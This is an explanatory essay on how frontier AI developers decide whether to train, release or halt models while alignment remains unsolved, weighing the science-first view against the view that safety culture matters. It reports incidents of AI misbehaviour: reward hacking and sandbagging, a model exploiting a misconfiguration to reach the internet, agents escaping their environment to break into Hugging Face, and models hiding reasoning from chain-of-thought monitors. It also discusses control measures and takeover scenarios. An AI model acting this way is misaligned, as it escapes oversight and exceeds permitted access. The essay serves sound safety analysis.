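# Deciding whether to train, release or stop AI models while alignment remains unsolved

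## The decisions an AI developer makes between planning a model and releasing it

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, or Anthropic, which makes Claude. Between planning a new model and releasing it, the company decides at a series of set points whether to proceed, proceed with limits, wait or stop. It makes these decisions without proof that the model will behave as intended, because nobody yet knows how to produce such proof.

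### Alignment, and why it counts as unsolved

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, including in situations nobody tested. Untested situations are the hard part because engineers do not write a model's behavior line by line. They train a very large network on text and other data, reward it for good results, and then test it to find out what it does. However long they test it, users will bring situations the testers never thought of.

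Rewards also go wrong through the familiar problem of reward hacking, in which a model scores highly in training without doing what its trainers wanted. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists reward hacking, deception and unauthorized access as behaviors that become more dangerous as models learn to carry out cyberattacks. Tests can mislead too, since a model may perform worse under evaluation than in real use, which researchers call sandbagging.

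Calling alignment unsolved means that no one can establish beforehand that a given model won't misbehave, not that models usually do. Developers also concede that their models fall short even of their own written aims. When OpenAI updated its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to act, in October 2026, it said that current models did not yet fully reflect the document, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

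Solving alignment would not remove the danger of misuse. A criminal can do harm with a model that does exactly what he asks, so a developer deciding whether to release a model has to consider malicious users as well as misalignment.

### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

Developers have published part of how they plan to make these decisions in safety frameworks, policies that link dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards or a stop. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, compared these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The shared elements it listed include conditions for halting development, timetables for testing and oversight arrangements, though it noted that each policy takes its own approach.

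OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, sets two capability thresholds in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It addresses only harms that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. In cybersecurity, a model reaches "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to attacks at scale, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches "Critical" if it can use tools, without human help, to find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them, or if it can devise and execute new kinds of attack given only a high-level goal. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI needs them while the model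 is still in development, and must "halt further development" until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate.

This question arose in August 2026 for Astra, then an unreleased model. On August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber ability. On September 1, in *Path to Astra*, it concluded that the model met the threshold. Between those dates, OpenAI imposed its strictest security rules on Astra. Some training and evaluation met those rules, but OpenAI kept "a significant number of workloads" paused until they did too. OpenAI therefore acted before it was sure the model met the threshold, and the pause was partial. In a halt of this kind, the company that has to stop also writes the standard for starting again.

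At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reviews a report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then makes a recommendation. The company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the process. By April 2026, Anthropic had given its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees, the power to request outside review of the company's risk reports and to approve the choice of reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators. One of them, METR, is to assess alignment and monitoring around OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the agreements as providing deep access and public reporting but does not mention a power to stop anything.

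### One model, from plan to withdrawal

Evidence about a model accumulates as it moves through these stages, and so does the cost of stopping it.

**Pretraining** is the first and largest training stage, in which a model learns to predict text and other data. Before it begins, the company has no model to test, only forecasts drawn from smaller and older models and a plan for the computers. Stopping at this point wastes less than stopping later because the main expense still lies ahead, but it leaves machines idle and loses time to rivals. Anthropic chose to delay the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision had nothing to do with any safety incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The chief executive and the heads of research generally decide whether to start pretraining. OpenAI's framework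 ties the advisory group's reviews to deployments, and to a checkpoint during development where forecasts suggest a severe risk, so it does not schedule a review for the start of a pretraining run.

Once the run is under way, engineers can watch perplexity, a measure of how well the model predicts how a text continues. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reported that OpenAI calls it the closest thing the company has to an IQ for a model. Perplexity is a limited guide to danger. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories can hardly compare their figures and that the measure misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Many of those gains come in the next stage.

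**Reinforcement learning** is the later training stage in which the developer rewards the model for completing tasks. These tasks may involve running code or using other tools, so a model can do damage during this stage, before anyone has decided to deploy it. In September 2026, a research model in training at OpenAI exploited a network misconfiguration to get limited access to the internet, and the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

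The developer now has much more evidence, because it can test snapshots of the model and check records of what it did. It can also stop a run at short notice, and the people who do so may be quite junior. Under the monitoring rules that OpenAI described in August, an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary goes to the safety, security and research teams, who must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. IT之家 reported that by November the company could cut off further output from a research workload within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The company's leaders decide whether to begin or resume a large run.

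Precautions are more burdensome at this stage. OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored, and wrote that its new security requirements brought "great cost and delays to frontier research." It has since argued, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would amount to a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI presented that as an aspiration, explaining that each new level of capability brings new complexity, which makes it hard to match the rigor of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power.

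**Internal deployment** is a developer's use of a model inside the company, whether or not the public can use it. Outsiders can easily overlook this decision because there is no launch. It may be when the model first gets real freedom to act. At OpenAI, employees can connect a model to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure. A sealed test environment no longer contains the model, so OpenAI says it relies more on alignment, system-level protections and live monitoring, according to IT之家. Internal deployment therefore depends partly on alignment, which the developer cannot yet guarantee.

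If a company doesn't let its staff use a model, it loses no sales, but its research slows. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement when it helps as much as giving every researcher a highly capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. A company that withholds such a model gives up that help, while its competitors may not. OpenAI's framework requires a review of significant internal agents if they substantially advance the frontier of capability. It also requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model rated High in cybersecurity.

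**Limited access** lets selected outsiders use a model. It is a form of staged release, in which a developer releases a model in steps, by size, capability or group of users, and watches for harm between steps. On November 5, 2026, OpenAI gave a small group of vetted customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws. OpenAI gives the model a cybersecurity rating of Critical. According to company figures reported in CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, its researchers had used the model to find 81 previously unknown Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classed as high severity. They had also used it to help develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. These results are a reason to give the model to defenders but keep it from almost everyone else.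 Refusing even limited access would leave defenders without the tool and the developer without any feedback trusted users might have given before a wider launch.

**General release** makes a model available to the public or to any paying customer. By this stage the developer has run automated tests and may have commissioned slower work, such as laboratory studies or attempts by outside experts to break the safeguards. OpenAI treats any one-time test as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because people keep finding better ways to draw them out after launch. The advisory group can use this evidence to recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stricter conditions.

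Refusing at this stage directly reduces a developer's revenue and weakens its market position. Under OpenAI's framework, the company may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm the facts rigorously, publicly acknowledge the change and judge that the overall risk will not meaningfully rise, and it must remain more protective than the rival.

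**Withdrawal** comes last, when the developer has its best evidence, a record of how people have used the model. It may also be the most awkward time to act, because customers have built products on the model and a recall looks like an admission of fault. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, once people have downloaded them. In the main text of its framework, OpenAI commits to checking any reasonable evidence that its safeguards are failing and reviewing whether they suffice, but it names no event that would require it to withdraw a model. Its leaders would therefore decide, unless a court or government intervened first.

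### Safety culture, and the other things that can stop a model

These decisions depend heavily on judgment, and a company's safety culture shapes that judgment. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the term in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident. It developed the idea in 1988, but people still used the phrase loosely, and the group then set out a definition in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991). *Safety Culture* defines the term as the set of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals that gives safety issues, as an overriding priority, "the attention warranted by their significance." The original wording concerned nuclear plants, but by 2016 the IAEA had a version without that restriction, which the radiation-protection glossary ICRPaedia reproduces in *Safety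 culture* (2019). Applied to AI companies, the term means the shared habits and priorities that determine how much weight safety gets when it conflicts with speed or money.

INSAG expected every organization to reply that it did all this already, so it looked for outward signs. It asked whether staff follow procedures when a quicker method is available, and whether they stop and think when something unforeseen happens. It also asked whether the plant's reward system encourages output at the expense of safety, and how managers talk to staff who are worried about a safety-related delay in restarting the plant. The panel considered good procedures necessary but inadequate if people carried them out mechanically.

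Chernobyl shows why a rulebook is not enough. *Chernobyl*, a blog post by the consultancy Aerossurance, relays secondhand an official finding that the operators put the reactor into a dangerously unstable state, yet on several vital points broke no operating rule because none existed. According to the post, nobody had told the operating organization how hazardous that type of reactor was at low power. The comparison with AI holds only in part, because someone could have warned the Chernobyl operators about their reactor, whereas no one can yet give an AI developer a full account of how its next model will behave.

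A written rule, a commercial incentive, an outside order or the company's culture can each stop a model, and a halted training run may look the same from outside whichever is responsible. A written rule stops the run when a stated condition occurs, even if no one is worried. A commercial incentive stops it when continuing would cost the company more than waiting, perhaps because a security breach is frightening customers or the computers would earn more on other work. An outside order comes from a court, a regulator or a government and binds the company whatever its staff think. Culture can stop a run even when the other three give no reason to stop or favor continuing, if someone raises a concern that no rule covers and the people in charge accept the loss.

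In practice the four overlap. OpenAI's staff apply the thresholds in its framework using what the company calls holistic judgment, so how strictly a rule applies may depend on who reads the test results. Anthropic comprehensively rewrote its policy in February 2026 and clarified in April that it remains free to pause development even when the policy does not require it, so both culture and commercial calculation can influence that choice. OpenAI covers some of its outside obligations, under Californian and European law, in a separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, while its Preparedness Framework contains the company's own rules. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", as quoted by ITPro. No court has yet tested that claim.

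People disagree about how much an AI developer's organizational conduct matters while alignment remains unsolved. The science-first view is that catastrophic risk comes mainly from the missing science, so better conduct cannot remove it. Others reply that companies still decide whether to train a larger model, release it or stop, and that their culture can change those decisions.

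## The case that unsolved alignment science, not organizational conduct, sets the risk

The fullest argument for the science-first view began as a reply to two Twitter remarks by Joshua Achiam, who later became OpenAI's head of mission alignment. In 2021 he wrote that AI developers would "get there" if they adopted the safety practices common in other professional engineering fields. He shared the worry that AI could wipe out humanity, but thought most people who held it had been remarkably foolish to reject those practices. In 2022 he added that the field should write a proper specification, hundreds of pages long, of how an AI system should behave in each area of use and how much error to tolerate.

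Steven Byrnes, a full-time AI safety researcher, answered him in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, by which Byrnes means AI able to do what the most capable people do, such as founding and running an innovative company for years without help. He had spent 2015 to 2021 as a physicist at an engineering firm whose staff built guidance systems for nuclear missiles, though he did not do that work himself and does not claim to be an expert in it. He admires the practices Achiam recommends. His objection is that nobody knows how to apply them to AGI:

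1. Good safety practice works where engineers know what a system should do and understand how it can fail.
2. For very capable AI, nobody knows either.
3. So good practice cannot yet make such a system safe, and a careful company can meet the same failure as a careless one.

### What engineers know about a sensor

A sensor's designers know how often it must output a measurement, under what conditions, and how much noise and drift are acceptable. They also have models that predict the device's performance from the tolerances of its parts. They subject it to heat, vibration, vacuum and radiation mainly to compare the results with the models' predictions. If a device passes a test but gives results the models did not predict, the engineers have missed something.

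This method can work even when a full rehearsal is impossible. Byrnes's colleagues built a component for the Parker Solar Probe, a spacecraft that flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. They could not test it there first, but it worked.

Byrnes's account of good engineering includes what the previous section called safety culture. He wants staff who care about getting things right when nobody is watching, and organizations that study their near misses. Their diligence helps ensure that the finished device matches the design, but it can't make up for a missing theory of how the device fails.

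Byrnes then imagines asking an AGI to do what Jeff Bezos did. When Bezos founded Amazon in 1994, nobody could have specified how to run a modern cloud computing business, because no such business existed. An AGI that founded companies would likewise be valuable because it would pursue plans its makers had never thought of. It would also make too many decisions, too quickly, for people to check.

An obvious reply is to specify only what the system must not do. One reader of the post pointed to Nancy Leveson's accident-prevention methods, which use control theory to identify unwanted outcomes and the conditions that make them possible. Byrnes had already considered a list of prohibitions, and argued that a clever AI that obeys only the letter of the rules will find loopholes, however long the list is. A single rule against doing bad things would be enough for an AI that reliably obeys the spirit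 of its rules, he argued, but nobody knows how to build one. Leveson's approach doesn't depend on the AI having good intentions, so it may still help people decide what access to withhold from an AI, even if it can't make the AI trustworthy.

Another reader proposed aiming lower, for example at a model that resists certain attacks 99.99 percent of the time. Byrnes compared this to engineering a car for a warm, dry indoor track and then driving it fast in cold rain. Present models can be reliable in a familiar situation without being robust to changes in it. He noted that after years of effort, nobody had made a language model that users could not trick into breaking its rules.

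Gradual progress doesn't reassure Byrnes either. If a nuclear weapon of a certain size might ignite the atmosphere, testing one a tenth as large, and then one two tenths as large, would not show that the full-sized bomb was safe. AI developers get more warning than this comparison suggests, because weaker models have already misbehaved in ways that people could study. But those lessons have to hold for a system that can invent new technologies and may have a chance to entrench its own power. Byrnes thinks only a much deeper understanding could justify confidence that they will.

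A third reader suggested that if 99.9 percent of the AIs in a data center behaved well, they might police the rest, just as people build fairly dependable institutions out of undependable individuals. But redundancy works best when the parts fail independently. Copies of one model share the same training, so a situation that misleads one copy could mislead most of them.

### What OpenAI's chief scientist concedes

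The claim that nobody understands these systems well enough has support from inside the industry. In *An Alien Mind* (September 2026), Pachocki wrote that AI is "grown more than designed" and that even its developers can't fully understand its overall behavior. He called large training runs experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people running them.

Pachocki sees the central difficulty as generalization, or how a model applies what it learned in training to new situations. He wrote that researchers have no satisfactory theory of it and probably won't develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. Both main ways of training a model to behave well have weaknesses.

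The first approach is to reward behavior that fits a written description of how the model should act. This works well on average but depends on which situations the training covers. Pachocki gave the example of OpenAI's agents, which escaped their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents respected a limit on manipulating people but took other actions that were out of scope and contrary to the spirit of their training. Developers can also draw on what a model absorbed in pretraining, for instance by steering it toward the well-behaved characters in its data. Intensive training on difficult goals can then teach the model to bend its good-sounding reasoning to justify whatever achieves the goal.

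Since the training is imperfect, OpenAI relies heavily on chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works. The company rewards the model for results and tries not to reward or punish the reasoning, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. Pachocki reported that this method is becoming less dependable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which trainers do have to supervise. Models are also better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing it out.

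Pachocki concluded that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer," where scaling means training with ever more computing power. This claim is narrower than the science-first view. He did not say that developers should stop immediately, and he reported that GPT-6 Astra was significantly better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

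Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, called most current language models pretty well aligned in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), but was very worried about future ones. In September 2026 he put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence." If he is right, Anthropic is willing to be careful but doesn't yet know how to make superintelligence safe.

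### The strongest version, and a plan to escape it

Byrnes leaves open how likely a careful company is to fail, but Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute do not. The title of their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a fair summary of their position. "It" is superintelligence, an AI smarter and more capable than humans. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz specifies in *Book Review* that the claim assumes someone builds it under roughly present conditions, with roughly current techniques. He would add "probably" before "dies" but otherwise agrees.

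On the book's website, in *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent, and thus not a threat?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that they don't think it "technically possible for any team using anything like modern methods" to build a superintelligence without catastrophe. In their view, even a company with an excellent safety culture would fail.

Yudkowsky had already written in *AGI Ruin* that he did not think the task was impossible in principle. If a textbook arrived from a hundred years in the future, containing the simple ideas that turn out to work, he thought people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. In this thought experiment, only people's knowledge changes, while the people and their institutions stay the same. Albergotti (2025) reported in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* that the book compares the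 present state of that knowledge to alchemy.

Companies also could not learn by failing. In his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Adler discussed the book's comparison with spaceflight and noted that a failed landing sets engineers back years and hundreds of millions of dollars, but they can try again. The book argues that nobody would survive a failed attempt at superintelligence to make another.

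These claims go well beyond what Pachocki and Hubinger concede. A reviewer for Lawfare judged the book's central thesis unproven because it depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI could actually overthrow humanity, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman system. Not knowing how a system will behave justifies serious worry but doesn't by itself establish that disaster is nearly certain, and today's models provide only indirect evidence about a superintelligence that doesn't exist.

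Developers hope to use AI itself to fill the gap in knowledge. Pachocki wants OpenAI to build an automated AI researcher, work on alignment with it, and use the results to support safety cases for more capable systems. In an early encouraging sign, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, said that basic methods for using weaker models to help oversee stronger ones had worked better than he expected, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*.

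Opponents see the plan to have AI solve alignment as an admission that a company's own researchers probably can't solve it in time. The company is then relying on an untried method for a problem of unknown difficulty, and it has to trust the AI's research before it knows how to make AI trustworthy. A developer might answer that the plan is dangerous but safer than leaving the job to less careful rivals. That would justify choosing the plan over a worse one, but it wouldn't show that the plan is likely to work.

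### "Operational excellence"

In December 2026 Mowshowitz made a related criticism of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had written that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it. Mowshowitz called this the "operational excellence" theory of alignment, the belief that good execution and moderate caution can reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

Mowshowitz granted that the theory is partly true. Developers can certainly make things worse by blundering, and for today's systems safeguards solve most problems in practice, apart from economic and social effects. But he objected that Amodei asserts the rest without arguing for it. Amodei believes AI can be built safely and promises that Anthropic would stop if it could no longer do so. Mowshowitz found no explanation of why Amodei believes this, or why he expects to notice if he is wrong.

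Mowshowitz also doubted Anthropic's "race to the top," a strategy of showing that responsible practices are possible so that competition pushes other companies to copy them. Anthropic has to stay near the frontier for this to work, which encourages other companies to hurry too. If the best practices in the industry are still "woefully inadequate," as he thinks, spreading them does not make up for speeding up the race.

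In October, he had credited the company in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) with a relatively strong safety culture that he still considered inadequate. He wrote that if the main requirement is to run a careful organization that cares about the future, Anthropic can probably meet it, but that things look grim for everyone if the problems go well beyond that. His disagreement with Amodei is therefore mostly about how hard alignment is. A record of well-run launches can't settle it, because such a record shows only that a company can handle the systems it already has, and the dispute is about systems that no company has handled.

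### From "culture cannot make it safe" to "culture does not matter"

If nobody knows how to make a very capable system safe, a company with a good safety culture can't make it safe either. But this covers only what happens once the company goes ahead. To conclude that culture doesn't matter, we must also assume it has no effect on whether the company goes ahead.

An invented example shows how much this addition can matter. Let *b* be the chance that a company builds a dangerous system before anyone knows how to align it, and *f* the chance of catastrophe if it does. The risk from that company is *b* × *f*. Suppose that *f* is 0.9 and that no amount of care can change it. If *b* is 0.8, the risk is 0.72. If a culture that makes the company more willing to stop lowers *b* to 0.4, the risk falls to 0.36, even with no progress in alignment. The higher *f* is, the more each reduction in *b* lowers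 the risk, so a very pessimistic view of the science strengthens the case for a culture that can refuse to build.

Someone might answer that *b* won't change, because no company's leaders would give up so much money and influence, or that changing it would make little difference, because a rival would build the system instead. Either could be true, but these are claims about companies and competition, which alignment research can't establish.

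The pessimists usually think organizational conduct matters too. Byrnes regards high-reliability practices as the bare minimum for getting a new system right the first time. If they seem impossible to apply to AGI, he writes, people had better "shut up and do the impossible." Even if the knowledge existed, he adds, current AI companies seem to lack the culture, the time and generally even the desire to use it rigorously. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that an AI company would bungle alignment even if it were technically possible. As evidence that large companies can cut corners and stay competitive, they cite Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people. In their view, conduct would decide the outcome once the science allowed anyone to succeed.

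Conduct also affects how quickly the science advances. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics but gives priority to automating AI research, including alignment research. Another leadership might divide its staff and computers differently. He also observed that progress in alignment has usually been intertwined with progress in AI generally, which makes stopping a harder choice. His strongest argument for continuing to train smarter models quickly is that defenders will need them against other people's AI. A halt could therefore do harm even if Byrnes is right about what engineers don't know.

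### Stopping is a decision

Several people who stress how little anyone knows about alignment also want developers to slow down or stop. Yudkowsky and Soares write that a company which feels forced to race should be "begging world leaders to put an end to the suicide race." Pachocki wrote that OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own if necessary, and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. In November he proposed shared limits for developers. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September rather than contribute to its race with OpenAI, and wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly," as Axios reported.

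None of these steps requires a solution to alignment. A company can end a training run, or a government can forbid one, if it wants to and accepts the downsides. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that the hard questions are whether such restraint is feasible and desirable in practice, especially between countries, where political will might change a great deal as AI transforms the world.

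Someone also has to recognize when stopping is needed. Commenting on Pachocki's essay, Mowshowitz praised its candor but noted that OpenAI's default plan was still to move quickly toward AI that improves itself. A company might sincerely promise to stop when it can no longer proceed safely, yet never agree that the moment has come. The evidence may not settle the question either. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* warns that using AI to align AI will probably solve some easier problems and then leave developers in an ambiguous situation, where they must either gamble on deploying a superhuman system or block it. The people in charge must then decide while the science is unfinished, and their choice will depend partly on whether employees feel able to report bad news and how much weight leaders give it.

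## The case that organizations still choose whether to proceed

Someone can accept nearly all of the science-first view and still hold that a company's culture reduces risk, because a company that can't make a system safe can decline to build or release it. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, distinguishes safety progress (getting better at making AI safe), risk evaluation (judging how dangerous the next step is) and capability restraint (holding back when necessary). A company that is weak at safety progress can still practice capability restraint. Carlsmith writes that people who admit slowing down might be necessary for human survival, but won't consider it, are planning to die in the scenarios where it is necessary.

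### The step that plans for safe AI leave out

Raymond Arnold, who works on the online forum LessWrong, made the organizational argument in detail in March 2023. In *“Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment” is organizationally hard*, he examined a family of plans, OpenAI's among them, that run roughly as follows:

1. Build weak AI and use it to find ways of aligning stronger AI.
2. Keep each system under control with the best available techniques while gradually increasing its power.
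3. Run the organization well enough that people really use those techniques, and put the project on hold if the next system would be too dangerous.
4. Arrive at a powerful, aligned AGI and do something useful with it.

Most of the debate Arnold had seen was about whether the techniques in the first two steps would work. Developers usually left the third step unstated. He assumed for the sake of argument that the techniques could work and asked what kind of company could carry out the plan.

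In his sketch, some AIs help with alignment research while others watch them, and one another, for signs of deception or long-term planning. Staff also test the AIs with staged temptations, such as a prompt in which the AI's human captor has turned away, leaving car keys and a gun within reach. Before each increase in power, the people in charge ask whether the next generation is safe to run. It might copy itself onto the internet and start gathering resources, collude with other AIs, or fail in a way nobody has imagined. Any one of these would be enough for a disaster, so ruling out only some of them offers little reassurance.

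Each time, Arnold writes, putting the project on indefinite pause has to be "a real, live possibility." He says everyone with power in the company, including the engineers, who could take their insights to another company, must treat being ready to stop as one of their main jobs. If a team lacks this readiness, he thinks its plan amounts to building AGI and causing a catastrophe. He also cites an essay by the AI safety researcher Scott Garrabrant, who argues that nobody should trust a "yes" from a process that could never produce a "no." By that standard, a safety review that could never lead the company to stop provides no evidence of safety.

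### Why a company has to prepare to stop

A company following such a plan doesn't know beforehand which increase in power will be dangerous, so it may have to stop at any of them with little warning. Arnold doubts that it could improvise a stop.

Part of his reasoning comes from his experience as a manager. When a project halts, people wait for instructions. Their manager can tell them to do nothing, which demoralizes them, or let them find their own work, and they may keep making AI more capable without supervision. Giving them new tasks takes attention the manager needs for the dangerous model. If employees don't know what would happen to them in a pause, they may fear for their jobs, and leaders may put off a tense conversation. Researchers who disagree with the pause can leave and continue the work somewhere less careful.

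Precautions can fail well before a pause, because staff who don't believe in the danger find ways around them. A former biology lab worker told Arnold that lab staff generally put in as little safety effort as they could get away with, while leaders argued for the lowest safety category they could defend. A reader replied with a similar story about his wife's high-containment lab, where people in positive-pressure suits put off replacing filters and batteries. These anecdotes are secondhand, but the trained scientists in the second knew that the viruses could make them ill, whereas staff at an AI company don't all agree that there is a danger.

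Another reader asked whether AI labs could adopt stop-work authority, a rule in some industries that lets any employee halt work they consider unsafe. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for security alerts is similar but narrower. Staff can use it to stop a run that seems to be breaking out of its limits, but not to stop the company from starting a larger one.

A reader who had spent years in chip and self-driving car design described how companies in those industries often have a separate verification team, sometimes larger than the design team, that tries to find as many important bugs as possible. A senior group that includes the chief executive then reviews the evidence and decides whether to deploy, wait or deploy a reduced version. So companies do build organizations that can refuse to deploy, at least when a bad product could cost them billions. An AI developer could copy this arrangement, but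 its senior group would have weaker evidence, because AI developers know less precisely than chip designers what their product is supposed to do.

### The hospital graph

Arnold also looked at research on organizations that do dangerous, complicated work and rarely fail, such as nuclear power plants and aircraft carriers. Some American healthcare organizations set out in 2007 to learn from them. He reproduced a graph from Genesis Health System, an Iowa company serving five hospitals, in which the rate of serious safety events fell over eight years of changes to management and culture.

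Hospital staff badly want to avoid killing patients, and they usually find out when they have killed one. Arnold reasoned that if improvement took eight years even in hospitals, an AI company that expected to build AGI sooner should start changing immediately. He noted that Shane Legg of Google DeepMind had put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 50 percent.

The hospital company's report was so vague that Arnold didn't know what "serious safety event rate" meant, and he wasn't sure he believed the healthcare industry's claims about its progress. He later said he assumed the graph was exaggerated and confused, though he still thought it hinted at a minimum time for such a change. Even that is doubtful, since one company's record of its own improvement can't show what caused it, and a young company may be easier to change than an old hospital. Arnold advised founders to stay small until they were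 confident in their culture. Still, the graph makes it harder to believe that a company could acquire a new culture in the week it discovers a dangerous model.

He also admitted that he wasn't sure he could argue persuasively for his boldest claim. He thought a company had to rank this kind of organizational competence among its top three priorities or it would eventually cause a catastrophe, while people at AI companies seemed to him to rank it somewhere in their top seven. He based this view on a decade of trying to change cultures and finding it hard.

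### Amodei's argument that the risk depends on choices

Arnold warned companies from outside, whereas Amodei runs one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei set out the "operational excellence" view that Mowshowitz criticized. He rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and wrote that people have to ask how to build AI as well as whether to build it.

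He gave two examples. Whether criminals can use a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers install and how they test them. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong." He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small.

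Amodei's argument is most secure on holding a model back, because a company can do that without understanding what has gone wrong. Careful training and looking inside the model help only as far as the techniques work, and the science-first view disputes how well they work. Amodei had acknowledged in September that people still understand only a tiny fraction of what goes on inside these models, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). His argument therefore gives much stronger support to the claim that choices can reduce the risk than to the claim that they can make it very small.

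Amodei also gave an example of Anthropic's "race to the top." He asks recruits who join because of a responsible practice to explain this to the companies they turned down. After a few do, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, liked the effect but worried that candidates might praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, misleading the other companies about how much recruits value it.

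Amodei still considers a general pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable." He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from the technology, and believes it can be built safely. He promises, in parentheses, that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe differently.

With those words, the chief executive of a frontier developer accepts that ignorance could be a reason to stop and that his company could act on it. But the promise depends on the people with the most reason not to change their minds doing so. In September, as Infobae pointed out, Anthropic had committed to only one step on its own, letting in outside evaluators, while slowing down depended on others. The company's later pretraining delay, which Lotz (2026) covered in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, shows that it will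 make some sacrifice. Amodei doesn't ask the public to rely on such gestures, and he also wants legislation.

### Halving the risk without learning anything

The earlier example of a company that becomes more willing to stop assumed a 90 percent chance of catastrophe if it went ahead, but the arithmetic doesn't require such pessimism. Suppose instead that going ahead carries a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, and that there is a 90 percent chance that the company proceeds past what it understands, meaning that it builds a system whose behavior it can't predict well enough to trust. The risk is

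0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18, or 18 percent.

If a better safety culture cuts the chance of proceeding to 45 percent, the risk becomes

0.45 × 0.20 = 0.09, or 9 percent.

If a scientific advance halved the 20 percent and the company stayed just as reckless, the risk would also fall to 9 percent.

Competition is the most serious reason to doubt the example, which assumes that nobody else proceeds if the company doesn't. If a rival with the same 20 percent chance of catastrophe is certain to build whatever the company turns down, the world faces a 20 percent risk either way.

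The example also covers only one decision, but a developer faces a new one with each generation of models. Over five generations, with the same odds each time and independent outcomes, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63 percent for the reckless company and 38 percent for the careful one. The careful company is still much safer, but its risk is now more than half the reckless company's. Restraint loses some of its relative advantage over a long series of decisions unless the 20 percent falls in the meantime.

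The argument also assumes that refusing does no harm. Pachocki's argument that defenders will need smarter models is a reason to doubt this, as are the medical advances Amodei hopes for.

Finally, the calculation assumes that the company refuses dangerous and less dangerous systems equally often. Suppose half of the systems it might build carry a 35 percent chance of catastrophe and the other half 5 percent, which still averages 20. If the company refuses every system in one half and builds as before in the other, it proceeds half as often. Its risk falls from 18 percent to about 2 if it refuses the riskier half, but only to almost 16 if it refuses the safer half.

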